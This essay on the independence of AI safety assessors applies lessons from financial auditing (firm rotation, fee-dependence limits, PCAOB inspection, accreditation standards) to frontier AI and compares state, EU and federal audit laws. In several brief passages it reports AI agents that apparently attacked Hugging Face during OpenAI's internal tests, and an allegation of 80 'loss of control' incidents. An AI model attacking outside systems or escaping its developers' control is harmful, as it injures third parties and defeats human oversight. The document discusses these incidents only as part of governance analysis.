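In the United States, the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must leave it after five years, but their firm can stay indefinitely. The European Union also limits the firm's tenure, normally to ten years. A member state can extend this to 20 years if the company puts the work out to public tender, or to 24 if two or more firms audit it jointly. In exceptional cases, a regulator can grant two more years. After leaving, the firm can't audit the company again for four years.

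Congress considered mandatory rotation of audit firms in 2002 but asked for a study first. The General Accounting Office's *Required Study on the Potential Effects of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation* (2003) found that most large accounting firms expected a new auditor's first year to cost over 20% more than later years. The estimate is weak evidence of the cost because it came from firms that stood to lose clients. The report concluded that rotation might not be the most efficient way to protect independence. The PCAOB raised the idea again in 2011 and dropped it after strong opposition.

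Italy provides better evidence because it has required firm rotation since the 1970s, with a nine-year limit during the period studied. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) uses data on both fees and hours. Incoming auditors worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year but charged about 16% less, then raised their fees later. Outgoing auditors charged about 7% more in their final year, with no sign that they worked less. The quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years, the opposite of what supporters of rotation would hope for. The comparison does not show how Italian auditors would have behaved if they had expected to keep their clients indefinitely.

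Changing only the partner seems to do less harm than changing the whole firm, but it may also do little good. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used confidential PCAOB data on American audits. They found no evidence that audit quality declined over a partner's five-year term, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. Fees rose and hours fell over the term. These results may mean that rotation is unnecessary, or that the five-year limit replaces partners before they get comfortable enough for quality to decline.

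Evidence from Gujarat shows more clearly that rotation alone is not enough. The state's three-year limit on audit firms, far tighter than Europe's, did not stop the false reports. The factory also chose the incoming auditor, who therefore had the same reason to please it.

Cooling-off rules cover auditors who take jobs at their clients. Section 206 bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive, finance chief or equivalent worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. A firm that ignores the rule loses the client, so both sides have a reason to obey. European law makes a key audit partner wait two years before taking a senior post at the client.

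In the other direction, Rule 2-01 bars someone who leaves a company to join its auditor from taking part in auditing any period during which they worked there, however long ago they left. By the same principle, an engineer who helped train an AI model should never assess that model, but might reasonably assess its successor.

### Who appoints the auditor, and who inspects it

The European Union's regulation lists "the existing system whereby the auditee selects and pays the auditor" among the risks it should mitigate. It keeps that system but tries to take the choice of auditor away from managers. The audit committee, the board members who oversee the company's accounts, must propose at least two audit firms after a tender and give reasons for preferring one. It must also consider any published inspection findings about the firms. A contract clause that restricts which auditor shareholders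 may choose, such as a condition on a bank loan, has no legal force.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made a listed company's audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor. The committee's members must be independent directors. Section 204 requires the auditor to tell the committee about important accounting disagreements with managers.

Managers still have influence. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that informal talks with managers played a meaningful part in how chairs judged the auditor, including its independence. Chairs also valued keeping the same audit team. Both habits are understandable, since managers see the auditor's daily work and a new team has a lot to learn, but managers are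 likely to speak less favorably of a tough auditor that has annoyed them.

Inspection adds a check that the client cannot influence. PCAOB inspectors select completed audits, read the auditor's working papers, and decide whether the evidence supported the opinion. They found insufficient evidence in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits for being risky, so these rates do not estimate failure across the profession, and insufficient evidence does not mean that the accounts were wrong. The findings do show that an accredited firm can sign an opinion without having done adequate work.

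*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) examines auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. A diplomatic dispute kept American inspectors out of China and several European countries, so the study could compare auditors in those places with auditors in countries that admitted inspectors. Auditors in countries that admitted inspectors issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in companies' internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that cooperate may differ in other ways, so the study is less conclusive than a randomised trial, but it agrees with the Gujarat evidence that auditors behave differently when someone may re-check their work.

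The value of published inspection reports is less certain. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that companies did not seem to consider them a useful guide to an auditor's quality. One reason may be that the PCAOB must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Audit committee chairs now tell the PCAOB that they use the reports, particularly to compare firms and follow trends, but these statements are weaker evidence than their hiring decisions.

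Inspection also drives some auditors out of the market. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left were worse on average than those that stayed, and their clients became more likely to receive a going-concern warning from the next auditor. The exits probably benefited investors on balance, but a field with only a handful of assessors could not sustain many departures, even of weak ones.

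Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026) puts the PCAOB's 2026 budget at $362.1 million, 9.4% less than in 2025. A compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers provides $306.0 million of it, so the auditors that the PCAOB inspects do not choose whether to fund it.

American audit inspection was both shrinking and changing in 2026. A new quality-control standard, QC 1000, was due to take effect on 15 December (PCAOB, 2026). In June the board proposed loosening it, partly by dropping a requirement for the largest firms to have an outside check on their quality controls. The board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspections to concentrate on those controls (Cohn, 2026), and says in the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* that its oversight has been "largely reactive". Good controls could prevent many bad audits, but inspectors still need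 to open individual audit files to find out whether staff follow the controls.

The SEC is also setting up its own group to pursue auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the group could replace the PCAOB as the main enforcer, though the SEC has not said so. The SEC's chief accountant complained that audit firms "slow roll" PCAOB investigations because the law keeps these confidential until they end. According to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*, the group will look for fundamental failures, such as an audit that no qualified person reviewed, and will not second-guess auditors' judgements.

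*PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reported better results at the six largest firms in August. The auditors may have improved, but the results are hard to interpret while the PCAOB, which inspects them, is losing money and reconsidering its methods.

### An assessor with four clients

An AI assessor that earned $1 million a year from each of four frontier developers, and had no other income, would get 25% of its revenue from each client, well above the usual limits of 10% and 15%. If all clients paid the same, it would need seven to bring each below 15% and eleven to bring each below 10%.

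There are too few frontier developers for an assessor to keep each client below 15% of its fees. METR's first Frontier Risk Report covered four companies. If all paid equal fees, adding xAI would lower each company's share to 20%. Reaching seven would mean recruiting companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which may not want to hire an American assessor. Even if seven developers agreed, the limit would perversely favor a monopoly. With equal fees and one assessor per developer, a single assessor would have to serve all seven, because losing even one client to a rival would put it back over 15%.

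Under the European timetable, the four-client assessor would have to leave a client after about five years. That would make it more dependent on each of the remaining three, which would then supply 33% of its fees. The rule reduces dependence only if an auditor can replace the lost client with several smaller ones, as an accounting firm usually can.

The assessor has three ways out. It could ask for a higher limit, find other income, or have somebody else pay.

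Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI may need a higher limit on the share of an assessor's fees that comes from one client. A limit of 30% would let this assessor continue to earn $1 million of its $4 million in annual fees from one developer, but would not make losing that developer any less damaging. If the assessor's costs are $3.6 million a year, losing the developer would turn a $400,000 profit into a $600,000 loss. The assessor would probably have to dismiss staff, and everyone there would know that when drafting a harsh report. A higher limit would be more defensible with conditions such as a contract for several years that the developer could not cancel over a finding, a reserve equal to a year of one client's fees, and review of each report by another assessor before publication. Europe already uses outside review when a client's share of fees is too high.

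The assessor could also reduce each developer's share of its income by earning more elsewhere. With the same four contracts, it would need a further $2.67 million (40% of its total income) to bring each developer down to 15%, or $6 million (60%) to bring each down to 10%. The money could come from testing AI for hospitals or banks, from governments, or from donors. It should not come from selling other services to the four developers, which would increase each one's share and bring back the conflict that the service bans address. One foundation should not replace the developers as the dominant source either. If that foundation held a large stake in a developer, the assessor would still depend on a funder with an interest in the audit's result, and the terms would be less visible.

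If someone else paid the assessor, the developers would no longer directly control the fees. If the four developers paid equal amounts into a common fund, they would still supply all the assessor's income, but no single developer could stop paying because of an unwelcome report. The 15% calculation would then be of little use to readers, who would need to know who controls the fund and who can dismiss the assessor. METR's refusal of fees has a similar effect.

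### Shares held by former laboratory staff

Accountants can usually comply with the investment ban quickly by selling their shares. Former staff of private AI developers often cannot sell theirs, so an assessor that wants to hire someone who has trained a frontier model may find that most candidates still own part of their former employer.

Suppose a biosecurity specialist holds $2 million of shares in her former employer. If an adverse report delays a product and lowers the company's value by 5%, she loses $100,000. Disclosing the shares would let readers know about the conflict but would not reduce it. A trust wouldn't help much either, since she would know which shares she had put in.

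Accounting rules bar everyone on an audit team from holding direct equity in the company they audit. Brundage and colleagues propose a less strict rule that would bar only lead auditors, who would also have to disclose indirect conflicts. Anthropic's condition that its assessors hold no equity is closer to the accounting rule.

The softer rule keeps scarce experts available and relies on the lead to notice a biased contribution. This is reasonable for work that others can check, such as a set of chemistry questions that a colleague without shares can rerun. It is less convincing when the specialist alone judges whether an ambiguous answer would have helped an attacker, because the lead may know too little chemistry to disagree. A better rule would depend on whether someone without a stake can reproduce the work. Specialists with shares could then take measurements but not make the final judgement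 on what the results mean.

A former employee of one AI developer who still owns its shares could also profit from assessing a rival harshly. Accounting rules focus on holdings in the client, which is adequate when an auditor's clients come from many industries. In AI, a few companies compete for the same customers, so a lead auditor should not hold shares in any of them, or should at least disclose shares in the client's competitors.

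Index funds need a more relaxed rule. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier companies are in public share indices, so an ordinary pension may include their shares. If 5% of a $200,000 pension were in the developer's shares, a 10% fall in the share price would cost the pension's owner $1,000. American rules allow indirect holdings unless they are material, and AI assessors could adopt the same rule.

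### Rules without an audit committee or an inspector

An AI safety assessor could adopt some of these rules now, without a new law or the developer's consent. It could refuse contingent fees, bar its lead auditors from owning shares in frontier developers, and keep developers' former employees from assessing models they had worked on. It could also publish the share of its income that comes from each client.

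For AI safety audits, the ban on auditors providing other services to their clients would need to cover designing safeguards, training the model and selling monitoring software, rather than bookkeeping and payroll. Auditors could still recommend repairs, as financial auditors do when they find weak controls.

Rotation needs more caution. A ten-year limit would be pointless for companies that are little more than ten years old, or younger. If AI assessors instead had to leave after three years and stay away for four, each developer would need at least three qualified assessors to take turns, and each new assessor would spend part of its first year learning unfamiliar systems. Changing the lead person every few years while keeping the organisation would be less disruptive, though a charity with fifteen staff might have nobody to take over. The evidence from accounting is too weak to justify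 anything stricter than that yet.

Several other rules depend on an audit committee, which receives the warning about fee dependence, approves other services, and hears disagreements with managers. An AI developer could give these jobs to a committee of outside directors, which would be better than letting the team that built a model choose its assessor. But financial audit committees represent shareholders, who want to know whether the accounts are true because they lose money if the accounts are false. If a model helps someone make a nerve agent, most of the victims will be strangers to the company, and directors who answer to shareholders have less reason to choose a strict assessor to protect them.

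No public body has a general power to open an AI assessor's files, re-run its tests and publish what it finds. Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the PCAOB to do this. Until one exists, relying parties have to take an assessor's word that it follows whatever independence rules it has adopted. Partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers also had independence rules, and broke them.

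## What standards bodies and AI laws require of assessors

Many fields outside accountancy rely on accreditation, in which a higher body confirms that an assessor is competent and impartial. Testing laboratories, lift inspectors and firms that certify factories are commonly accredited. The rules come from international standards, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have recently added rules specifically for AI.

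### The accreditation chain

Anthropic's certificate for its AI management system illustrates how accreditation works. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation should manage its AI. ISO does not audit or accredit anyone, so Anthropic had Schellman, an American certification firm, audit it against the standard. Schellman holds accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board, which checks certification firms against a separate standard for assessors.

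An accreditation body reads an assessor's files, interviews its staff, watches some of its audits, and comes back periodically. It can suspend an assessor that falls short. Accreditation bodies follow their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and review one another.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and ways of correcting mistakes. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may give dangerous answers, so a company could meet it in full and still release a model that helps someone make a nerve agent.

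### The impartiality rules

Inspection is the accredited activity most like an AI evaluation, because an inspector examines a particular item and judges its condition. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 divides inspection bodies into three types. (ISO was revising the standard in 2025, so readers should check which edition an accreditation cites.)

| Type | Relationship to the inspected party | Main safeguard | Nearest AI equivalent |
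|---|---|---|---|
| A | Independent | Does not design, make, supply, own, use or maintain the items it inspects | A charity that only tests models |
| B | A separate unit that inspects only for its own organisation | Inspectors have no part in designing or making the items | A developer's internal testing team |
| C | A unit of an organisation that makes or uses such items, and may inspect for outsiders | The same person cannot both design and inspect an item | A developer's testing team that also tests other companies' models |

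Bodies of all three types can hold accreditation, so an accredited inspection body isn't necessarily independent. Readers have to check its type to find out whether it is.

Many AI assessors would find it hard to meet Type A literally, because it bars them from using the items they inspect. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The European Union's AI Act is more practical and lets assessors use a system they have assessed if they need it for their own operations. That makes sense for office work, but an assessor should avoid having a model analyse evidence about itself.

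ISO/IEC 17065 bars bodies that certify products from designing, making, distributing or maintaining the products they certify, and from acting as consultants to their clients. Someone who took no part in the evaluation must decide whether to certify. The standard also requires a way for outside interests to oversee the body's impartiality, usually a committee in which no single interest dominates. If the body's managers ignore the committee's advice, the committee's members can take independent action, such as telling the authorities. An AI assessor could set up such a committee without waiting for a law, and invite insurers, hospitals and biosecurity specialists to join.

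The standard for bodies that audit management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1, lists four of the five threats in the accountants' code, leaving out advocacy. An assessor that has consulted for a client on its management system must normally wait two years before certifying that system. The assessor also may not suggest that certification would be easier or cheaper if the client hired a particular consultant.

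ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies these rules to auditors of AI management systems and adds requirements on their knowledge of AI and the length of audits. The requirements on length make it harder for a firm competing on price to skip tests.

### What accreditation leaves in place

These standards all let the client choose and pay its assessor. ISO/IEC 17021-1 treats income from clients as a potential threat to impartiality, which the assessor must manage. None of the standards limits how much of an assessor's income may come from one client, as the European Union does for financial auditors. A developer that dislikes a strict assessor can give its next contract to another accredited one.

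Assessors usually pay the body that accredits them, so the same problem can recur between the two. European law deals with this by having each member state appoint a single, non-profit accreditation body and requiring assessors, in most cases, to apply to the one in their own country. The United States has several accreditation bodies that compete for business, so an assessor has more opportunity to look for a lenient one.

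Auditors in Gujarat had to renew their certification every two years, and many still reported false readings. Accreditation can remove assessors who lack the skill to find faults and may discourage some dishonest ones, but it doesn't change who gains from a favourable report.

NTIA, an American government agency that advises on telecommunications, reported similar doubts in its 2024 *AI Accountability Policy Report*. Some organisations that responded warned against relying on any formal definition of independence, because auditors can be "captured" by whoever pays them. The agency also thought that strict credentials, or credentials controlled by too few bodies, could reduce the supply of evaluators. It suggested that openness about an audit's methods and goals may be the most important check on quality. This is plausible when others can repeat the test, but less so when the evidence is confidential.

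Accrediting assessors of frontier AI is also difficult because there are still no detailed, accepted criteria for auditing a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities, so that an assessor might qualify to test for hacking risks but not biological ones. People relying on an audit would learn much more from this than from the word "accredited" alone. But the programme would need staff who can judge the best assessors, and such people are scarce.

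### AEF-1, a standard written by assessors

The assessors have also written their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, which NPR describes as an industry group, published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors.

Assessors know best which contract terms hinder their work, but they also have a reason to write conditions they can already meet. A shared minimum could still protect readers by making it harder for a developer to shop for an assessor that accepts poor terms, but only if most competent assessors refuse to go below it.

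The conflict-of-interest rules have drawn the most detailed criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines a brother and sister who found an AI developer with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is assessing the developer, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace the shares he gave up.

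Bak-Coleman uses the story to illustrate several gaps in AEF-1. He says its check for employment ties misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and he considers the standard too relaxed about family and friends. AEF-1 requires assessors to disclose ownership by a competitor of the developer but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an assessor. An assessor's donors can also hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them.

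His tone is hostile, but most of these gaps would be easy to close. Accounting rules already cover former employees and relatives, and a ban on negotiating for a job during an assessment would barely burden honest assessors. Disclosing donors' stakes matters most for charities such as METR, which have replaced fees with donations. Such disclosure is harder to enforce because a foundation may not know everything its benefactor owns.

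Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address a developer's power to deny future access to an assessor whose findings it dislikes. He seems right, but the same is true of any code that binds only assessors. The developer would have to give up that power by contract, or a law would have to take it away.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) calls for embedded assessors that no frontier developer owns or governs, that have no other significant business with the developers, and that accept no reward tied to their findings. It also calls for assessors to keep full editorial control and to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. It says developers should embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree.

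More than 100 people signed the letter, but signing it doesn't show that a signatory's own contracts meet AEF-1. Some later arrangements do not fit the letter well. Accenture's business group built around Claude looks like significant other business, which would count against Faculty as an embedded assessor of Anthropic. Transluce accepted a contract that bars it from publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models, which is hard to reconcile with full editorial control. Although Transluce's head of governance chairs the Forum, Transluce did not get everything the Forum had asked for two months earlier.

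### How seven legal texts define an independent assessor

Laws can bind developers as well as assessors. The texts below cover different kinds of AI, and some do not concern frontier models.

Under the EU's AI Act, assessors approved by a national authority, called "notified bodies", check some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric tools. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, covers the most capable models. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of very large online platforms and search engines. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to select job candidates.

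The other three are American state laws passed in 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), in July. California's governor approved two bills on 9 September. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) creates a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organisations", and *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) sets up a public register of AI auditors.

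| Law | Barred ties | Fee rules | Who appoints | Who checks the assessor | Publication | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (notified bodies) | Dependence on the developer, its competitors or others with an economic interest; design work; consultancy | No specific limit | Developer, in most cases | National authority | No general duty to publish the assessment | August 2025 for the rules on assessors |
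| EU Code of Practice | Financial, operational or management dependence on the developer | No specific limit | Developer | No dedicated body | Summary, where needed to manage serious risks | August 2025; voluntary |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Conflicts of interest; related non-audit services for 12 months before and after; over ten consecutive years of audits | Fee cannot depend on the result | Platform | No dedicated body | Report, minus confidential parts, within three months | August 2023 for the first platforms |
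| New York City Local Law 144 | Work on the tool; employment by, or a financial interest in, the employer or vendor | No specific limit | Employer or vendor | Nobody | Summary of results before the tool's use | January 2023; enforced from July 2023 |
| Illinois SB 315 | A financial interest of either party in the other | Fee cannot depend on the result | Developer | Nobody | Redacted report and summary within 30 days | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
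| California SB 813 | Operational or management dependence; state to set criteria on other conflicts | Market rates; fee cannot depend on the result | Auditee, if it wants an audit | State agency designates and may suspend | Yearly report on methods and funding; no duty to publish audits | January 2027; criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Interests likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work; some recent staff of the auditee; job talks during the audit | Reasonable pay allowed | Auditee | State agency may investigate complaints | Report goes to the auditee only | Registration compulsory from January 2029 |

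All seven leave the choice of assessor mainly to the company that needs the assessment, and none forbids that company from paying the assessor. Under the AI Act, however, a public authority assesses some systems that police and immigration authorities use. The laws are meant to make it safer for companies to pay their own assessors, mainly by barring particular ties and, in three of the laws, fees that depend on the result.

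These rules would apply differently to the invented firm that assesses a developer and also sells it monitoring software. Under Article 37, the firm could not audit a platform's monitoring within 12 months of selling that software. AB 1405 would bar it from auditing monitoring that it had materially designed, and a state agency could reasonably treat a contract ten times the size of the fee as a disqualifying business interest. The result in Illinois is less certain because the act bars a "financial interest" without defining it, and a court might read the phrase to mean shares and loans but not an ordinary sales contract.

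The European code and SB 813 both require an assessor to have no operational or management dependence on the company and to be free from its control when reaching conclusions. The European code also rules out financial dependence, but it doesn't specify how much income from one developer makes an assessor dependent, so two companies could apply the rule very differently.

The code also exempts a developer from independent external evaluation if it searches early enough for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one, or if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The first exception is understandable while assessors are few, but it gives developers little reason to help increase their number. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports the results of a workshop on the qualifications and independence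 such evaluators should have.

### Illinois

Illinois is the only state that requires independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It takes effect in January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), but the duties to publish a safety framework and have a yearly audit begin a year later.

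The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, which include writing, publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The audit covers the developer's conduct, so the auditor who signs it does not vouch for the safety of any model. A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could get a clean report.

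In other respects, the act requires more than any current developer-assessor contract with publicly known terms. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The audit report must describe the methods used, name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer must publish the report within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

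The developer can still make the auditor's work harder by requiring them to read documents on its premises and by restricting note-taking and copying. An auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to defend a harsh conclusion months later, or to show another assessor how they reached it.

The ban on financial interests applies in both directions, so a developer could not hire an assessor in which it had invested. The ban would have applied to OpenAI if it had bought Goodfire and then hired it for the audit. The act sets no minimum size for a banned interest, so neither organisation may have even a trivial holding in the other. But the ban does not cover individuals, so if the auditor who signs the report held $2 million of the developer's shares, the report would only have to list the holding as a conflict.

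The Illinois General Assembly also created no body to accredit auditors, inspect their files or punish careless ones. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these hardly exist yet for frontier AI. A developer that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues think a single audit at their second assurance level would cost about the same amount, so publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

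Developers may not have to follow the act for long. If a future federal law has equivalent or stricter audit requirements, the state can let them comply with that law instead.

### California

California's two laws impose closer checks on assessors, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate assessors that show enough expertise and independence. It must write the criteria by January 2028, after consulting working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Designated assessors will report each year any changes in their funding that bear on their independence. Connecticut had already authorised a voluntary pilot of such assessors in May, though the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, which sponsored SB 813, calls the California law the first of its kind in the nation.

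A developer might volunteer for an audit because it could help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes the fact of an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer would benefit most from a lenient audit that the jury didn't know was lenient, so the quality of the state's criteria will matter a good deal.

AB 1405 will bar anyone from selling or conducting a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows the safety framework California already requires would probably count, but testing whether its model can give instructions for making a nerve agent might not. Much of METR's and Apollo's work could therefore fall outside the law.

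The state registers auditors but does not accredit them. To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies its name, contact details, relevant credentials, a short description of its services and an account of its procedures. The state publishes this information with a statement that it does not endorse any auditor. The agency may investigate reported misconduct but has no duty to inspect an auditor that attracts no complaints. Because only the auditee receives the audit report, outsiders will rarely see enough to complain. The auditor's employees might see enough, and the law protects them if they complain.

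Before passing the bill, lawmakers weakened its rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final text bars them from seeking, negotiating or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. Bak-Coleman's hypothetical evaluator could not negotiate or accept his sister's offer during the assessment, but he could accept it the day the work ended, and he might guess beforehand that it was coming.

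The law lets licensed accountants and their firms satisfy its independence rules by following those of their own profession, and the state accountancy board handles complaints against them. The profession's rules are longer and better tested, so this need not lower standards. But it may give accounting firms an advantage over specialist charities, which often know much more about AI but have to learn a new set of rules.

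### The White House accord and the federal draft

There is no comparable federal statute. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, a list of voluntary steps. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

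The promise leaves most of the questions in the table open. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points out that nobody has settled who will fund the assessors, what access they will get or whom they will report to. A company could hire a firm that also sells it software, show that firm a few documents, keep the report private, and claim to have honoured the accord. The accord's main value may be political, because a company that has publicly accepted outside assessment will find it harder to oppose a law requiring it.

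The most developed federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released as a discussion draft in June. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing institute, would license private organisations to oversee frontier models for catastrophic risk. An organisation that found a serious breach would notify the U.S. attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to intervene.

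Licensing would give someone the power to remove a bad assessor, which Illinois lacks. Fathom has promoted this model for two years but concedes that many details still need work. It leaves open whether there should be one licensed assessor or a competitive market of them. That choice directly affects independence, because developers could shop around if there were several. OpenAI's proposal, which Fathom criticises, would have each developer hire its own auditor and limit the government to setting the audit method.

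The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry plans up to mid-September, and shows how many different proposals are now in circulation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that, in the meantime, safety claims rest on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select. This is true of nearly every assessment that needs confidential access, but not of all assessments, since METR has evaluated some Chinese models without their developers' help.

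### What happened under New York City's law

Local Law 144 is one of the few AI audit laws with a record long enough to study. An employer that uses software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before its use. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the software.

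The city's rules define independence fairly well. They exclude anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the software. They also exclude anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or vendor or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. An employer that breaks the law pays up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no report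 therefore cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring the law, which is the problem the title refers to.

*Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, draws on 16 interviews with people who worked under the law and reaches a similar conclusion, that the law failed to create an effective audit regime. The researchers blame unclear definitions, including that of an independent auditor, which left auditors, vendors and employers to decide in practice what the law required.

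The city department responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints. It received two between July 2023 and June 2025, according to an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. Few people complained, probably because rejected candidates seldom know that software played a part in the decision. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about such software, operators misdirected three quarters of them. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

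These findings concern employers' compliance and give little evidence about whether the auditors were honest, because nobody re-checked the published figures the way the engineers in Gujarat did. So few employers published an audit that a good definition of independence could not help candidates.

Illinois should avoid part of this problem. It has far fewer companies to watch, and a state agency must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have registered. In 2029, anyone can compare that list with the audit reports on those companies' websites. A developer that has not registered could escape this comparison, since outsiders would have to estimate how much computing power it used. Even if every registered company publishes a signed report, no Illinois official will be responsible for checking whether the auditors did the work.

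## How to measure the concentration of signing authority

Illinois law, like nearly every other law on AI assessment, lets each developer choose its own auditor, so nothing prevents all the developers from choosing the same one. Anyone judging whether that would do harm first needs to measure how far it has already happened. Signing authority is the power to issue reports that others accept as sufficient, weighted by how much depends on those reports. Counting the reports is easy, so most of the difficulty is in weighting them.

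### What to count

Suppose four signatories issue 20 reports in a year. A signs 10, B signs 5, C signs 3 and D signs 2. A signs the most, but its ten reports might all concern one developer that updates its model every month. C's three reports might cover the most popular chatbots, with 700 million users, while the other three signatories' reports cover products with 100 million users each. C would then sign 15% of the reports but cover 70% of the users.

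A regulator can count reports to see how many documents would come into doubt if a signatory turned out to be careless. Counting models serves much the same purpose, and a signatory can't raise its count by splitting its findings into several papers. Counting developers is better for working out who would need a new assessor. Weighting by users makes sense for everyday harms but works poorly for the worst risks, because a model that a company runs only internally has no public users. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own tests. No single count suits every purpose, so anyone who publishes a concentration figure should at least say what they counted.

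If two organisations sign a report as equals, the measure can credit each with half of it. If a lead auditor signs for its subcontractors, the lead should get full credit, since it alone answers for the conclusions. The Redwood researcher who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack worked under contract to METR, so this rule attributes the whole report to METR.

None of these counts includes what no outsider has examined. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the state attorney general alleges the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". METR's inquiry covered one of them. If the allegation is even roughly right, the number of incidents without an outside report matters far more than how evenly assessors share the few reports that exist.

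### Shares, the HHI and the effective number

The simplest measure is the top-firm share, which is 50% in the example because A signs 10 of 20 reports. However, it would be the same whether A had one rival or ten.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to assess mergers, takes everyone into account. It adds up the squares of the percentage shares:

HHI = 50² + 25² + 15² + 10² = 2,500 + 625 + 225 + 100 = 3,450

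The index reaches 10,000 when one signatory has signed every report. Squaring gives large shares extra weight and lets the index be read as a probability. If a reader picks a report at random, puts it back and picks again, there is a 34.5% chance that both picks have the same signatory.

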